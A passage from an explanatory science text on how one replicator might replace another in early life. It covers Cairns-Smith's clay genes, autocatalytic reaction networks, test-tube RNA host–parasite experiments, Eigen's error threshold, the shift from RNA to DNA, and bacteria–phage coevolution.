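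In the last stage, the organisms lose their clay. Cairns-Smith compared a line of organisms to a rope in which no fibre runs the whole length. A rope can be all hemp at one end and all sisal at the other if hemp fibres drop out as sisal ones come in. In the same way, nucleic acids could take on one task after another until the crystal genes had none left. They would only need to do the same jobs as the clay, not translate its information. But they would have needed the clay until they could direct the making of nucleotides themselves, which in Cairns-Smith's account they did through proteins. A nucleic acid that ruined its clay host before then would have lost its supply of nucleotides.

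Clay consists largely of silicon, oxygen and metals, while nucleic acids need carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, so the two would not have competed much for materials. The clay genes would have disappeared because organisms that had stopped maintaining them did as well as the others or better. This differs from the conflicts in which models give the faster side an advantage, and there may have been no contest at all. The review *The Origin of Life: Models and Data* describes a version of the replacement in which organic chains came away from the mineral surfaces, possibly because geochemical conditions changed.

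### Do crystals inherit their defects?

In *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis* (2007), Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues investigated whether a crystal can pass on the arrangement of its defects. They chose potassium hydrogen phthalate, a compound with no connection to the early Earth, because it allowed a well-defined test. It forms plates full of screw dislocations, line defects around which the crystal's layers wind in a spiral. Where a dislocation reaches the surface, the growing crystal forms a small hillock. If the dislocations run parallel through the plate, their positions could store information like the holes in a punched card, and every slice of the plate would hold the same pattern.

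The team used several kinds of microscope to locate the hillocks and measure how they were arranged. They then split "mother" crystals and let the pieces grow in a solution containing fluorescent dye, which made the new hillocks visible. If the arrangement was inherited, the glowing patterns in the "daughters" would match. The team concluded that crystal scientists need to explain how dislocations start at the molecular level. This is a serious gap for the theory, because a dislocation that starts during growth is a copying error. Until someone knows what causes new dislocations, there is no reason to expect them to be rare enough for selection to preserve a pattern. The experiment also tested only inheritance, not whether any pattern helped a crystal to leave more daughters.

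*Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* reports that experiments have not supported Cairns-Smith's clay scenario, and that other researchers could not replicate one result that had seemed to support it. Clay does help nucleotides join into chains, but it does so as a catalyst, not as a hereditary material.

Critics have also doubted that crystals could hold enough information. Christopher Wills and Jeffrey Bada, quoted on the advocate's website *The Origin of Life*, wrote that minerals could not carry enough for even the most primitive life. Cairns-Smith admitted that illites, the clays he had in mind for part of the sandstone story, often have only three or four layers. He answered that a hundred layers would be ample. His arithmetic is right, but he assumes that a crystal can copy a hundred layers accurately.

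Wills and Bada also asked why no trace of clay remains in living things. Cairns-Smith answered by comparing central biochemistry to a stone arch. An arch collapses if any stone is missing, so builders need scaffolding to put it up, which they later remove. The parts of central biochemistry depend on one another in the same way, so he inferred that they too once had a scaffold. Living things would contain no clay if he were right, but they would also contain none if clay genes had never existed, so its absence doesn't support his theory. The theory does make one testable claim, that crystal genes should still be forming if they form easily. He proposed looking for evolved ones near places where clays grow readily.

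### Metabolism first, with RNA as a parasite

Dyson proposed instead that metabolism came before replicating molecules. In his account, the earliest living things were collections of molecules that helped to make one another, but no molecule served as a template for its own copies. RNA then appeared as waste, or as a parasite that used the collection's products to copy itself. In *Evolution before genes*, Vasas, Fernando and colleagues consider this a possible origin of RNA.

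In Dyson's account, RNA begins as a parasite that need not help its host, whereas Cairns-Smith's nucleic acids survive their early stages because they are useful. A parasite has to copy itself from the beginning, and it must not destroy its host before the two come to depend on each other. Because Dyson's account begins with capture, it fits the general takeover argument better. But the host counts as a replicator only if it could pass on variations of its own, which is disputed.

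### How a reaction network sustains itself

Chemists call a reaction autocatalytic when its product speeds up its own formation. A set of molecules can be autocatalytic as a whole even if no molecule in it speeds up its own formation. Under the definition Vasas and colleagues give, each reaction must be catalysed by a molecule in the set, and the reactions must be able to build every molecule in the set from a "food set" of simple substances that the surroundings supply.

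Kauffman argued that such sets form spontaneously once a mixture is varied enough. In his model, the molecules are strings made from two kinds of unit. Strings can join or split, and each has the same small probability P of catalysing any given reaction. There are about 2^(M+1) different strings of up to M units, so increasing M gives each reaction more potential catalysts. With P = 0.0003, a value that Vasas and colleagues used, M = 10 gives about 2,050 different molecules and an average of 0.6 catalysts per reaction. M = 12 gives about 8,200 molecules and an average of 2.5, so most reactions have at least one catalyst. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) compares this with random networks, where small separate clusters merge into one large one when links become common enough.

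With M = 10 there are about 16,400 reactions, so the average molecule catalyses five of them, and more than 99% of molecules catalyse at least one. This is a weakness of the model, because real molecules are less likely to be catalysts. Vasas and colleagues therefore gave each molecule one probability of being a catalyst and, if it was one, another probability of catalysing a given reaction. Large networks still formed, but only at probabilities higher than those of any known random chemistry.

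Side reactions are another difficulty. Szathmáry considers a cycle that turns one molecule into two each time it runs. At each step, some of the material is lost to reactions outside the cycle. If σ is the average fraction that stays in (the geometric mean over the steps), a cycle of p steps grows only if

2σ^p > 1

A cycle can have at most six steps if 90% of the material stays in the cycle at each step, and at most 68 if 99% does. Szathmáry calls the resulting problem the paradox of specificity. Kauffman's sets need many kinds of molecule to form, but with more kinds there are more ways for material to be lost.

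### Can such a network evolve?

Natural selection needs networks that not only grow but also differ and pass on their differences. Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos argued in 2010 that the best-known models lacked these heritable differences. They examined a proposal in which droplets of mixed fats help more fats like those they already contain to enter. Vasas and colleagues later wrote that such a system quickly converges on a composition that its equations fix in advance. The droplets would then all end up the same, so selection could not favour one over another.

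*Evolution before genes* (2012), which the same three researchers wrote with Kauffman and Fernando, extended the criticism to Kauffman's networks and then found a way to overcome it. They simulated the networks inside compartments that grew and divided. Kauffman's original version always settled into one stable composition, so it could not evolve either. Letting some molecules block others made several stable compositions possible, but selection did not determine whether the networks switched between them.

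They succeeded when they added rare reactions that need no catalyst. Occasionally one of these produced a new molecule that started a self-sustaining loop. Vasas and colleagues call such a loop, or a group of linked ones, a core. Any single molecule from the core can regenerate all of it, along with the other molecules the core helps to make. When a compartment divides, a daughter therefore loses the core only if it inherits no core molecules. Selection can then act on two stable types, compartments with the core and compartments without it. In a population of 100 compartments, those with the core grew faster and became the majority. When Vasas and colleagues gave compartments without it an advantage of just 1%, the core became much rarer.

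The two papers are therefore compatible, because networks with a single stable composition cannot evolve, while networks that can gain and lose independent cores can evolve a little. It is uncertain how often suitable cores would arise. They appeared in only five of 460 simulated runs, even though catalysts were unrealistically common in the simulated networks. Vasas and colleagues knew of one laboratory example of an autocatalytic network of peptides (short protein-like chains), but its peptides also acted as templates for one another, and the theory is supposed to work without templates.

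*Enumeration of Autocatalytic Subsystems in Large Chemical Reaction Networks* (2025) searched a model of the central metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* and found two autocatalytic cores that an earlier method had missed. Such cores therefore exist in metabolism, but *E. coli*'s metabolism depends on enzymes encoded by genes. *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?* (2026) addresses the problem of scarce catalysts, and *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators* (2026) models catalytic networks before anything in them can copy itself. A network that forms easily would make Dyson's account more plausible, but it would still need to gain and lose cores to be a replicator.

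### What changes when molecules start copying themselves

Chen and Nowak, in *From Prelife to Life*, modelled the step from chemistry without copying to chemistry with it. They use "prelife" for a mixture in which strings of two units, 0 and 1, grow one unit at a time. Each string forms from exactly one shorter string, as 010 does from 01. Some strings can also act as templates for their own copies. The abundance x of string i changes according to

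dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ′ − (d + aᵢ₀ + aᵢ₁)xᵢ + xᵢ(r fᵢ − φ)

The first term is the rate at which the shorter string i′ grows into i. The second is the rate at which i disappears, either by decaying at rate d or by growing into the longer strings i0 or i1. The last term adds copying, where r is the overall copying rate, fᵢ is how well string i copies relative to the others, and φ is a removal rate that affects all strings equally and keeps the total at 1.

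When r is zero, small differences in chemistry have small effects. If 00 forms from 0 at a rate 10% higher than 01 does, and the two are otherwise alike, 00 is 10% more common. Copying magnifies such differences. Suppose that there are only three kinds of molecule, which form at the same rate of 1 and don't grow any longer. One copies itself with f = 1, another with f = 0.9, and the third cannot copy itself. Setting the rates of change to zero gives each an abundance of 1/(d + φ − r f), which leads to these shares:

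| Overall copying rate, r | f = 1 | f = 0.9 | Cannot copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 10 | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

At the highest rate, a 10% advantage in copying produces a tenfold difference in abundance, and the molecules that cannot copy themselves almost vanish. The change is more abrupt in Chen and Nowak's full model, where the strings that can copy themselves are long and therefore rare at first. Once r passes a threshold, life "takes over and destroys prelife", as they put it, and the string that copies best comes to dominate the mixture.

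The threshold is low. In Chen and Nowak's example, a template has to speed up production about fourfold. They compare this with measurements on activated G, one of RNA's four nucleotides in a form ready to link up. Two of these molecules join with a rate constant of 0.09 per molar per hour on their own and 430 per molar squared per hour on a template. The templated rate includes an extra factor of concentration, so it is four times the untemplated rate at a concentration of 4 × 0.09/430 molar, or about 0.8 millimolar.

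Copying can also make up for fragility. Chen and Nowak simulated two kinds of chain. One decayed twice as fast as the other but could copy itself at certain lengths. The sturdier kind was more common while copying was slow, but the fragile kind displaced it once copying was fast enough.

These results show how a small advantage in copying speed could lead to displacement, but they do not show a fast replicator displacing a slow one. Prelife is not a replicator, because its variations are not heritable, and it loses to molecules that can replicate. The model also supplies activated units at a constant concentration, so replicators can destroy prelife without harming their own supply, whereas Cairns-Smith's nucleic acids would have harmed theirs by destroying clay. The outcome also depends on new copies separating from their templates. When copies stay attached, growth slows as they accumulate,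 and unequal replicators can coexist.

### Speed or range of variation?

Nucleic acids have unlimited heredity, meaning that far more types are possible than there could be individuals, whereas reaction networks have limited heredity. Szathmáry attributes the difference to how each stores information. A network stores it in the stable composition to which its reactions return, and only a limited number of such compositions exist. A nucleic acid stores it in a sequence, and the same mechanism can copy almost any sequence equally well.

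For comparison, suppose that a crystal layer can take two forms and that a network has ten independent cores, each present or absent.

| Hereditary system | Possible types |
|---|---|
| Clay crystal with 4 layers | 16 |
| Network with 10 cores | 1,024 |
| Clay crystal with 100 layers | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Nucleic acid with 100 nucleotides | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

A network that tried a new combination every day would run out of new ones in less than three years, so even a much slower nucleic acid could eventually overtake it. This fits Bull's finding that speed mattered little when strings were short.

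The hundred-layer crystal is the exception, because if clay could copy it faithfully, the range of types would not explain why clay lost. Cairns-Smith's reasoning suggests that the range of effects would. A crystal gene acts mainly through its own shape and surface, and a material good at holding information is unlikely also to be the best membrane or catalyst. Nucleic acids came to act through proteins, which can do almost anything a cell needs. The advocate's essay on genetic takeover likewise suggests that access to better ways of building bodies may have driven the change. None of these explanations requires nucleic acids to have evolved faster than clay.

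These proposals are speculative. Neither clay genes nor evolving networks have left any known trace, and the first nucleotides may have come from ordinary geochemistry. If so, nucleic acids didn't replace an earlier replicator. The proposals may also overlap. Vasas and colleagues suggest that autocatalytic networks could have been the scaffold for an era of RNA-based life, in which RNA carried out many of the functions that DNA and proteins have now.

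### The four questions

1. *Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?* Nobody knows. There is no measured rate of adaptation for clay crystals or for networks without templates. In Chen and Nowak's model the winner copies itself and the loser does not, so there are no two rates of adaptation to compare.

2. *What did it come to control?* Heredity itself, if there was a takeover. This would be displacement, although clay would have lost only its role in living things and remains common as a mineral. Dyson's version would have started as capture.

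3. *Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?* Range is the best candidate, both in the number of possible types and in what they can do. Fidelity may have mattered as much, since crystals have yet to prove that they can copy a pattern accurately enough to evolve. Foresight played no part. Dependence would have protected the clay until nucleic acids could direct the making of their own nucleotides.

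4. *What did the slower side do in return?* There is no evidence of any defence. In Cairns-Smith's account, selection on clay would have favoured nucleic acids for as long as they were useful to it, so the older replicator would have helped to produce its own replacement.

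## RNA in the test tube: parasites, copying errors and the later move to DNA

Nobody has watched one hereditary material replace another, but since the 1960s biologists have been able to let RNA molecules compete in a test tube and measure how fast each kind multiplies. The fast molecules often win, but a fast molecule that depends on a slower one can destroy both.

### Spiegelman's experiment

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, and one of its genes encodes part of a replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They mixed it with purified replicase and the four kinds of nucleotide, waited 20 minutes, and used a small sample of the product to start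 a fresh mixture. They made 74 transfers and gradually shortened the wait to five minutes, so the molecules that were copied fastest left the most descendants.

After the fourth transfer, the mixture no longer produced RNA that could make viruses. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of the original genome and were multiplying 15 times as fast. Each new molecule needed only 17% as many nucleotides, which alone accounts for a factor of about six. The replicase also joined nucleotides 2.6 times as fast when copying the new template, and the two factors multiply to about 15. Mills and colleagues suggested that the new molecules also interacted more efficiently with the replicase.

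In a follow-up paper, *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) put the product's length at 550 letters (nucleotides), down from 3,600. Later accounts, including *Viruses and Evolution*, give 218 letters after 74 transfers, which doesn't fit the original measurements.

The RNA could lose so much because the experimenters supplied what the missing genes had provided. A virus needs genes for its replicase and its coat, but in the test tube these genes only added letters to copy. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all its genes but kept the sequence by which the replicase recognises a template.

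The winning molecule could therefore multiply only where someone supplied the enzyme. It was unlikely to regain the replicase gene in small steps, because a longer molecule with half the gene would copy more slowly and still make no enzyme. It could still improve in other ways. Levisohn and Spiegelman kept one of the four nucleotides scarce and obtained a variant that was no shorter than an earlier one but doubled every 1.16 minutes in these conditions, compared with 1.81 minutes for the earlier one.

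They also noted that the shortened molecules competed with the virus's own RNA for the replicase and could halt virus production, so they hoped the molecules would be useful as drugs. Inside an infected cell, such a molecule would be a parasite of the virus. The better it competed, the less virus RNA there would be to make the replicase that both needed.

### Short parasites and the hosts they depend on

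A group led by Norikazu Ichihashi, now at the University of Tokyo, studied this problem using an RNA that encodes its own replicase. The RNA is about 2,000 letters long, and the mixture around it contains the protein-making machinery of *E. coli*, which produces the replicase from the gene. Occasionally, a copying error deletes the gene but leaves the ends of the molecule, which the replicase recognises. The result is a parasite, often only about 220 letters long, that multiplies using replicase encoded by the complete molecules, which are its hosts.

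Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, grew this RNA both in an undivided mixture in a test tube and in water droplets in oil, each droplet with a radius of about a thousandth of a millimetre. Every five hours, they diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh ingredients. Parasites appeared within ten hours in both setups and came to outnumber the hosts about a hundred to one. In the undivided mixture, both kinds of RNA then dwindled until the team could no longer detect them, and neither reappeared in five more rounds. In the droplets, both kinds declined but recovered after 45 hours, and their numbers continued to rise and fall.

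A simulation of the same system helps to explain the difference. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, modelled up to five kinds of RNA in 300,000 compartments. With one kind of host and one kind of parasite, their equations for a single compartment become

dh/dt = a · h · h · (1 − (h + p)/C)

dp/dt = b · p · h · (1 − (h + p)/C)

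where h and p are the numbers of hosts and parasites, a and b are the rates at which the host's replicase copies each of them, and C is the number of molecules the compartment can support, which they set at 300. Both equations contain an extra h because only hosts supply replicase.

Suppose the replicase copies parasites twice as fast as hosts. A droplet that starts with one host and no parasites fills up with 300 hosts. If it starts with one of each, it ends with about 17 hosts and 283 parasites. If it contains only parasites, nothing is copied. A shared tube is like one huge droplet in which all the hosts are mixed with parasites.

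Bansho and colleagues give an example in which the average droplet contains 0.25 parasites and 0.0025 hosts, as it might after a crash. A host then has an e^(−0.25), or 78%, chance of being in a droplet without parasites. If every droplet with a host fills up, the average host leaves more than 230 descendants. But only one parasite in 400 shares a droplet with a host, so the average parasite leaves fewer than two. After a fivefold dilution, the hosts have increased and the parasites have declined. Hosts lose this advantage as parasites become common, which is why the numbers of both rise and fall. With an average of three parasites per droplet, only 5% of hosts have a droplet free of them. Stirring is also necessary because it merges and splits the droplets, carrying the successful hosts into new ones.

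Being spread out in space can protect replicators from parasites, even without walls between them. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, simulated an RNA world with short programs in place of molecules. Each program could copy only its neighbours on a grid. In earlier versions, any program could meet any other, and fast-copying parasites quickly drove them all extinct. On the grid, 12 of 20 runs died out. In the eight that survived to the end, the replicators spread in waves into empty territory, with parasites behind them. Parasites that wiped out the replicators around them had nothing left to copy them, while the replicators at the front of the wave kept spreading.

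### How the slower side fought back

The hosts in both systems also evolved defences. In one of Hickinbotham and colleagues' runs, the replicators began to overwrite themselves with their own code before copying another program. This left the code unchanged but delayed the copying of both hosts and parasites. If copying a host takes 60 steps and copying a parasite takes 20, an extra 60 steps before each copy raises the totals to 120 and 80, so the parasite's speed advantage falls from threefold to 1.5-fold. In this case, selection favoured slower copying. The replicators later evolved ways to tell copies of themselves from parasites.

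The RNA hosts evolved a similar filter. After 215 hours in droplets, Bansho and colleagues isolated one host and found four changes in the protein sequence of its replicase. When mixed with equal amounts of host and parasite, the original enzyme copied mostly parasites, while the evolved enzyme copied hosts and produced no detectable parasites. The protection was weaker when parasites initially outnumbered hosts a hundred to one, but the evolved host still multiplied about as much as the parasites did.

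Bull and colleagues set by hand how strongly genes could block memes, whereas the RNA hosts evolved their filter through selection in nine days. The droplets probably made this possible. A host with a more selective replicase keeps most of the benefit when the enzyme stays in the same droplet. In a shared tube, the enzyme would copy every other host equally well, so selection would favour its host only weakly.

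Faster copying also did not make the parasites better at adapting. A molecule of 220 letters has fewer ways to improve than one of 2,000, and it cannot change the enzyme it depends on. In Hickinbotham and colleagues' simulation, new parasites came from mutated replicators, not from older parasite lines.

### From one RNA to five, or to none

Mizuuchi and colleagues continued the droplet experiment for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours, starting from a single kind of host. At round 120, there were two main host lineages, each making a replicase that copied only its own lineage and, in one case, a parasite. By round 228, there were three host lineages and two parasite lineages, and one host made a replicase that copied all five. One parasite depended entirely on that host, while the other could use the replicase of any of the three. The lineages fluctuated wildly until about round 190, then coexisted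 fairly steadily.

The parasites helped maintain this balance. When Mizuuchi and colleagues removed the specialised parasite from their simulation, its host drove one of the other hosts to extinction, because that host copied slightly faster and resisted the remaining parasite better. When they removed the other parasite instead, the specialised parasite and its host both died out. In an experiment that combined one representative RNA from each lineage, one host soon disappeared, but the other four RNAs persisted for at least 22 rounds. Two repeats of the evolution experiment, both started from an early sample of the first, also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports that, in simulations, a host and a parasite could coexist under a wider range of conditions than two hosts could.

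A newer experiment had the opposite result. *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, which Ichihashi's group published in 2026, reports 5,000 hours of evolution, about 1,600 generations, in an automated reactor. The RNA lost its diversity and often died out. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026), the reactor stirred its contents continuously, whereas the older experiment had replaced most of the mixture once every five hours. More frequent dilution also left less time for copying. The group attributed the extinctions to highly competitive parasites and to hosts that had become worse at replicating.

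Frequent stirring breaks up the droplets in which hosts have escaped parasites. Yukawa, Yoshiyama and colleagues' conference paper *The influence of environmental conditions on diversity and extinction* (2026) reports experiments and simulations in which frequent stirring prevented the kind of coexistence that depends on how common each type is. It also kept the hosts scarce, which may have let harmful mutations build up through genetic drift. *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system*, an earlier test of the reactor, found that the fastest-copying host won with little mixing, while a parasite-resistant host won with more. The chemistry was the same in all these experiments, so the parasites' speed alone cannot explain which RNAs survived.

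Droplets can favour slower copying in another way. Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023) showed in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* that two cooperating genes can evolve to join into one long molecule, even though long molecules copy more slowly. Suppose each new droplet needs both genes and receives an average of one copy of each. It has a 63% chance of receiving at least one copy of a given molecule, so it gets both genes 40% of the time if they are separate and 63% of the time if they are joined.

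### How errors limit length

The joined molecule also has more places for copying errors because it is longer. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that such errors limit how long a sequence can be, a limit called the error threshold.

Suppose a sequence has L letters and each letter has a probability u of being miscopied. The chance that a copy contains no errors is (1 − u)^L, which is very close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Let σ be the selective advantage of the best sequence, meaning the number of copies it makes in the time an average mutant makes one. Of these σ copies, only σe^(−uL) are accurate. If this number is below 1, the mutants multiply faster than the accurate copies, and the best sequence disappears even though selection favours it. It can persist only if

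σe^(−uL) > 1, or L < (ln σ)/u

This simple version assumes a very large population and ignores the rare mutations that turn a mutant back into the best sequence. The limit rises in proportion to copying accuracy but only with the logarithm of the advantage. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a sequence ten times longer, while raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit.

Measured error rates vary widely. Bradwell, Combe and colleagues (2013), in *Correlation Between Mutation Rate and Genome Size in Riboviruses*, estimated 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ errors per letter each time Qβ's RNA is copied. Lee, Popodi and colleagues (2012), in *Rate and molecular spectrum of spontaneous mutations in the bacterium Escherichia coli*, found about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per letter per generation in *E. coli* DNA. The first row of the table uses an assumed rate of one error per hundred letters to represent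 copying without a good enzyme.

| Copying system | Errors per letter | Longest sequence if σ = 2 | Longest sequence if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude copying (assumed) | 10⁻² | 69 | 230 |
| RNA of the virus Qβ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 | 16,000 |
| DNA of *E. coli* | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 billion | 10 billion |

Qβ's genome has 4,217 letters by modern sequencing, just below the lower of its two limits. *E. coli*'s genome has about 4.6 million, far below either of its own. If *E. coli* copied its DNA as inaccurately as Qβ copies its RNA, every new genome would contain about 650 errors. The two species' actual error rates per letter imply about 0.6 errors per genome copy for Qβ and 0.001 for *E. coli*. The ratio is about 600, within the range of one to three orders of magnitude given in *Ongoing phenotypic and genomic changes in experimental coevolution of RNA bacteriophage*. The difference per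 genome is smaller than the difference per letter because Qβ's genome is so much shorter.

The error threshold creates a puzzle about early life, because accurate copying needs a good enzyme, a good enzyme needs a long gene, and a long gene needs accurate copying. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, suggest that the threshold was less strict before there were enzymes, because new strands tended to stay attached to their templates. A common sequence meets its matching strand more often, so it spends more time bound and unable to be copied. In the simplest case, growth per molecule is proportional to 1/√x, where x is the sequence's abundance, so a sequence that becomes a hundred times rarer multiplies ten times faster. This can preserve a good sequence that mutants would otherwise have crowded out.

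Paczkó and colleagues simulated sequences of ten letters and found that many could coexist despite high error rates. But whatever protects good sequences when they are rare also protects mediocre ones, which weakens selection. When building blocks were scarce in the simulations, competition became stronger and the fittest sequence could displace the others. It is unclear how well these results apply to sequences long enough to encode a useful enzyme.

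### Why cells store their genes in DNA

Most biologists think RNA carried genes before DNA did. One reason is that cells make DNA's nucleotides by modifying those of RNA. Another is that RNA can both store a sequence and catalyse reactions, whereas DNA in cells only stores sequences. If RNA did come first, DNA, which is less mutable, eventually replaced it as the carrier of genes in every known cell.

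Some of DNA's greater accuracy comes from its chemistry. It lacks an oxygen atom that makes RNA's chain easier to break, and it normally has a second strand from which enzymes can restore a damaged letter. But much of the difference in the table comes from the enzymes that copy and repair DNA. Better enzymes can also make RNA copying more accurate. Coronaviruses have RNA genomes of about 30,000 letters, roughly seven times the length of Qβ's, and encode an enzyme that removes copying errors.

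Accuracy explains why DNA could eventually support much longer genomes, but it may not explain why DNA first spread. The earliest DNA had none of today's repair enzymes, and it had to be useful straight away, as the first nucleic acids did in Cairns-Smith's account.

Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011), in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, proposed an advantage that DNA could have had from the start. In a system with only RNA, the same molecule has to be both a template and a catalyst, and it can't serve as a template while it is copying others. A mutant that spends less time as a catalyst therefore leaves more copies of itself. As such mutants spread, the system loses its catalysts and fills up with parasites. The short parasites in Ichihashi's experiments arose for the same reason, since whatever makes a molecule useful to others reduces how often it is copied itself.

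If the system also has DNA that can only be a template, catalysts copy RNA into DNA and DNA back into RNA, so new catalysts come from DNA. An RNA molecule no longer has to serve as a template for the system to reproduce, and mutants that give up catalysis to spend more time as templates gain less. Takeuchi and colleagues simulated this system on surfaces and inside compartments, and DNA evolved in both. On surfaces, it made the system more resistant to parasites, although the longer copying cycle slowed multiplication and cancelled at least part of the benefit. In compartments, it delayed the loss of catalysis. DNA's inability to catalyse anything was enough to produce these results, so they did not need to assume that it was more stable or more accurate than RNA.

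The simulations show that this route is possible, but not that life took it. Greater accuracy and the division of labour could also both have contributed, one explaining DNA's initial success and the other its later dominance.

An RNA gene can pass its sequence directly to DNA, whereas no information passed from clay to nucleic acids in the takeover Cairns-Smith proposed. DNA replaced RNA if we define the replicator by its material, but if we define it by its sequence, the same genes may have survived by moving into a medium that preserved them better. Cells still use RNA to carry instructions and build proteins, but they normally make it from DNA, so changes in an RNA molecule are usually lost when it breaks down. RNA viruses still store their genes in RNA, and they depend on cells to reproduce.

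### The four questions

1. *Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?* Spiegelman's short RNA multiplied 15 times faster than its ancestor, but that is a difference in copying speed. For the droplet experiments, the nearest thing to a rate of adaptation is Mizuuchi and colleagues' count of common mutations, 81 in the hosts and 37 in the main parasites. The hosts changed more in total, although the parasites, which were about a quarter as long, changed nearly twice as much per letter. DNA has a far lower mutation rate than RNA viruses do today, but no one knows which material adapted faster when both carried genes.

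2. *What did it come to control?* The short RNA displaced the long one when the experimenters supplied the replicase. When the hosts had to make it, parasites captured the enzyme, which ended in extinction in a shared tube and in coexistence in droplets. DNA displaced RNA as the hereditary material of cells and now determines which RNA they make. That is domestication of the more mutable material by the less mutable one.

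3. *Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?* Copying speed explains Spiegelman's result and the parasites' early success. Dependence explains why that success was self-defeating, and the amount of mixing determined whether the hosts could recover. DNA's success is better explained by fidelity, the division of labour, or both. Fidelity also extended the range of variation, since accurate copying allows longer sequences.

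4. *What did the slower side do in return?* The RNA hosts evolved a replicase that mostly excluded parasites, and the simulated replicators slowed down copying for everyone. Both defences needed droplets or space to keep some hosts alive while they evolved. RNA has no known defence against DNA, and in Takeuchi and colleagues' model it needed none, because systems with DNA kept their RNA catalysts working for longer.

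## Viruses and bacteria against slower-evolving hosts

The RNA hosts in Ichihashi's droplets evolved a defence against their parasites in nine days, but the same enzyme copied both, so their generations were about equally long. Animals and plants have much longer generations than the microbes that live on them. A virus can go through tens of thousands of generations during one human generation, and microbes have had this kind of advantage for hundreds of millions of years. If adapting faster were enough to gain control, microbes should have taken control of their hosts long ago.

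### How large the difference is

Biologists often compare speeds of evolution by counting substitutions, which are mutations that have spread through a whole population. If a population has N copies of a gene, and each copy gains mutations that neither help nor harm at a rate of u per generation, then Nu such mutations appear each generation. Each starts as one copy among N and has a 1/N chance of replacing the others by genetic drift. The population therefore gains u substitutions per generation, whatever its size, and dividing by the generation time in years gives a yearly rate.

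The table applies this to *E. coli* and humans. The *E. coli* figure uses the error rate given earlier and assumes three divisions a day. The human figure uses the common estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ errors per letter per generation. The influenza figure is a typical value from comparisons of viruses collected in different years.

| | Generation time | Substitutions per letter per year | Compared with humans |
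|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A virus | about 8 hours | 3 × 10⁻³ | 7 million times faster |
| *E. coli* | about 8 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 times faster |
| Human | about 27 years | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | |

Humans make about 50 times as many errors per DNA letter in each generation as *E. coli* does, because many cell divisions separate one generation's fertilised egg from the next. *E. coli* evolves faster only because it goes through so many more generations in the same time.

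Much of the change these rates measure does not improve fitness. The rates also exaggerate the hosts' disadvantage, because sex lets animals and plants combine useful variations from different ancestors, and vertebrates have antibody-producing cells that mutate and compete during a single infection.

### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

If speed helps in a conflict, selection should sometimes favour a higher mutation rate. Pál, Maciá and colleagues tested this in *Coevolution with viruses drives the evolution of bacterial mutation rates* (2007), using the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They let some populations evolve with phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others without them. After fewer than 200 bacterial generations, a quarter of the populations with phages had mutation rates 10 to 100 times higher than before. None of the populations without phages showed a significant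 change in mutation rate. The faster-mutating populations were also more likely to drive their phages extinct.

The mutators had defects in the genes for mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors. Such a defect makes resistance mutations more likely, and a bacterium that acquires one passes on the defect with the rest of its genome. The defect can therefore spread even though it gives no direct protection. It also makes harmful mutations more likely. Long, Sung and colleagues (2014), in *Mutation Rate, Spectrum, Topology, and Context-Dependency*, measured 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ errors per letter per generation in a strain of *P. fluorescens* that naturally lacks mismatch repair, about 100 times the rate in *E. coli*. In a genome of six million letters, that is roughly one new error in every seven copies.

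The advantage may not last. In *Impact of bacterial mutation rate on coevolutionary dynamics between bacteria and phages* (2010), mutators and ordinary bacteria of the same strain each evolved with the same kind of phage. The mutators soon became more resistant, and their phages could not keep up, but by the end of the experiment both kinds of bacteria were about equally resistant to their own phages. Harmful mutations are a further disadvantage. The review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* reports that populations of *P. fluorescens* carrying more of them lost fitness faster during coevolution and resisted their phages less well.

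Conflict can also speed up evolution without changing the mutation rate. Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, set up twelve cultures of the bacterium *P. fluorescens* with a phage called Φ2. Every 48 hours, they moved 1% of each culture to fresh broth, for a total of twelve transfers. In six cultures, they moved the bacteria and phages together, so both could evolve. In the other six, they killed the bacteria with chloroform at each transfer and gave the phages fresh bacteria of the original type, so only the phages could evolve.

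| At the end of the experiment | Both sides evolved | Only the phages evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Average genetic distance of phages from their ancestor | 22.7 | 11.1 |
| Average number of mutated sites in the phage population | 52.8 | 37.5 |
| Share of phage genetic variation that lay between populations | 45% | 6% |

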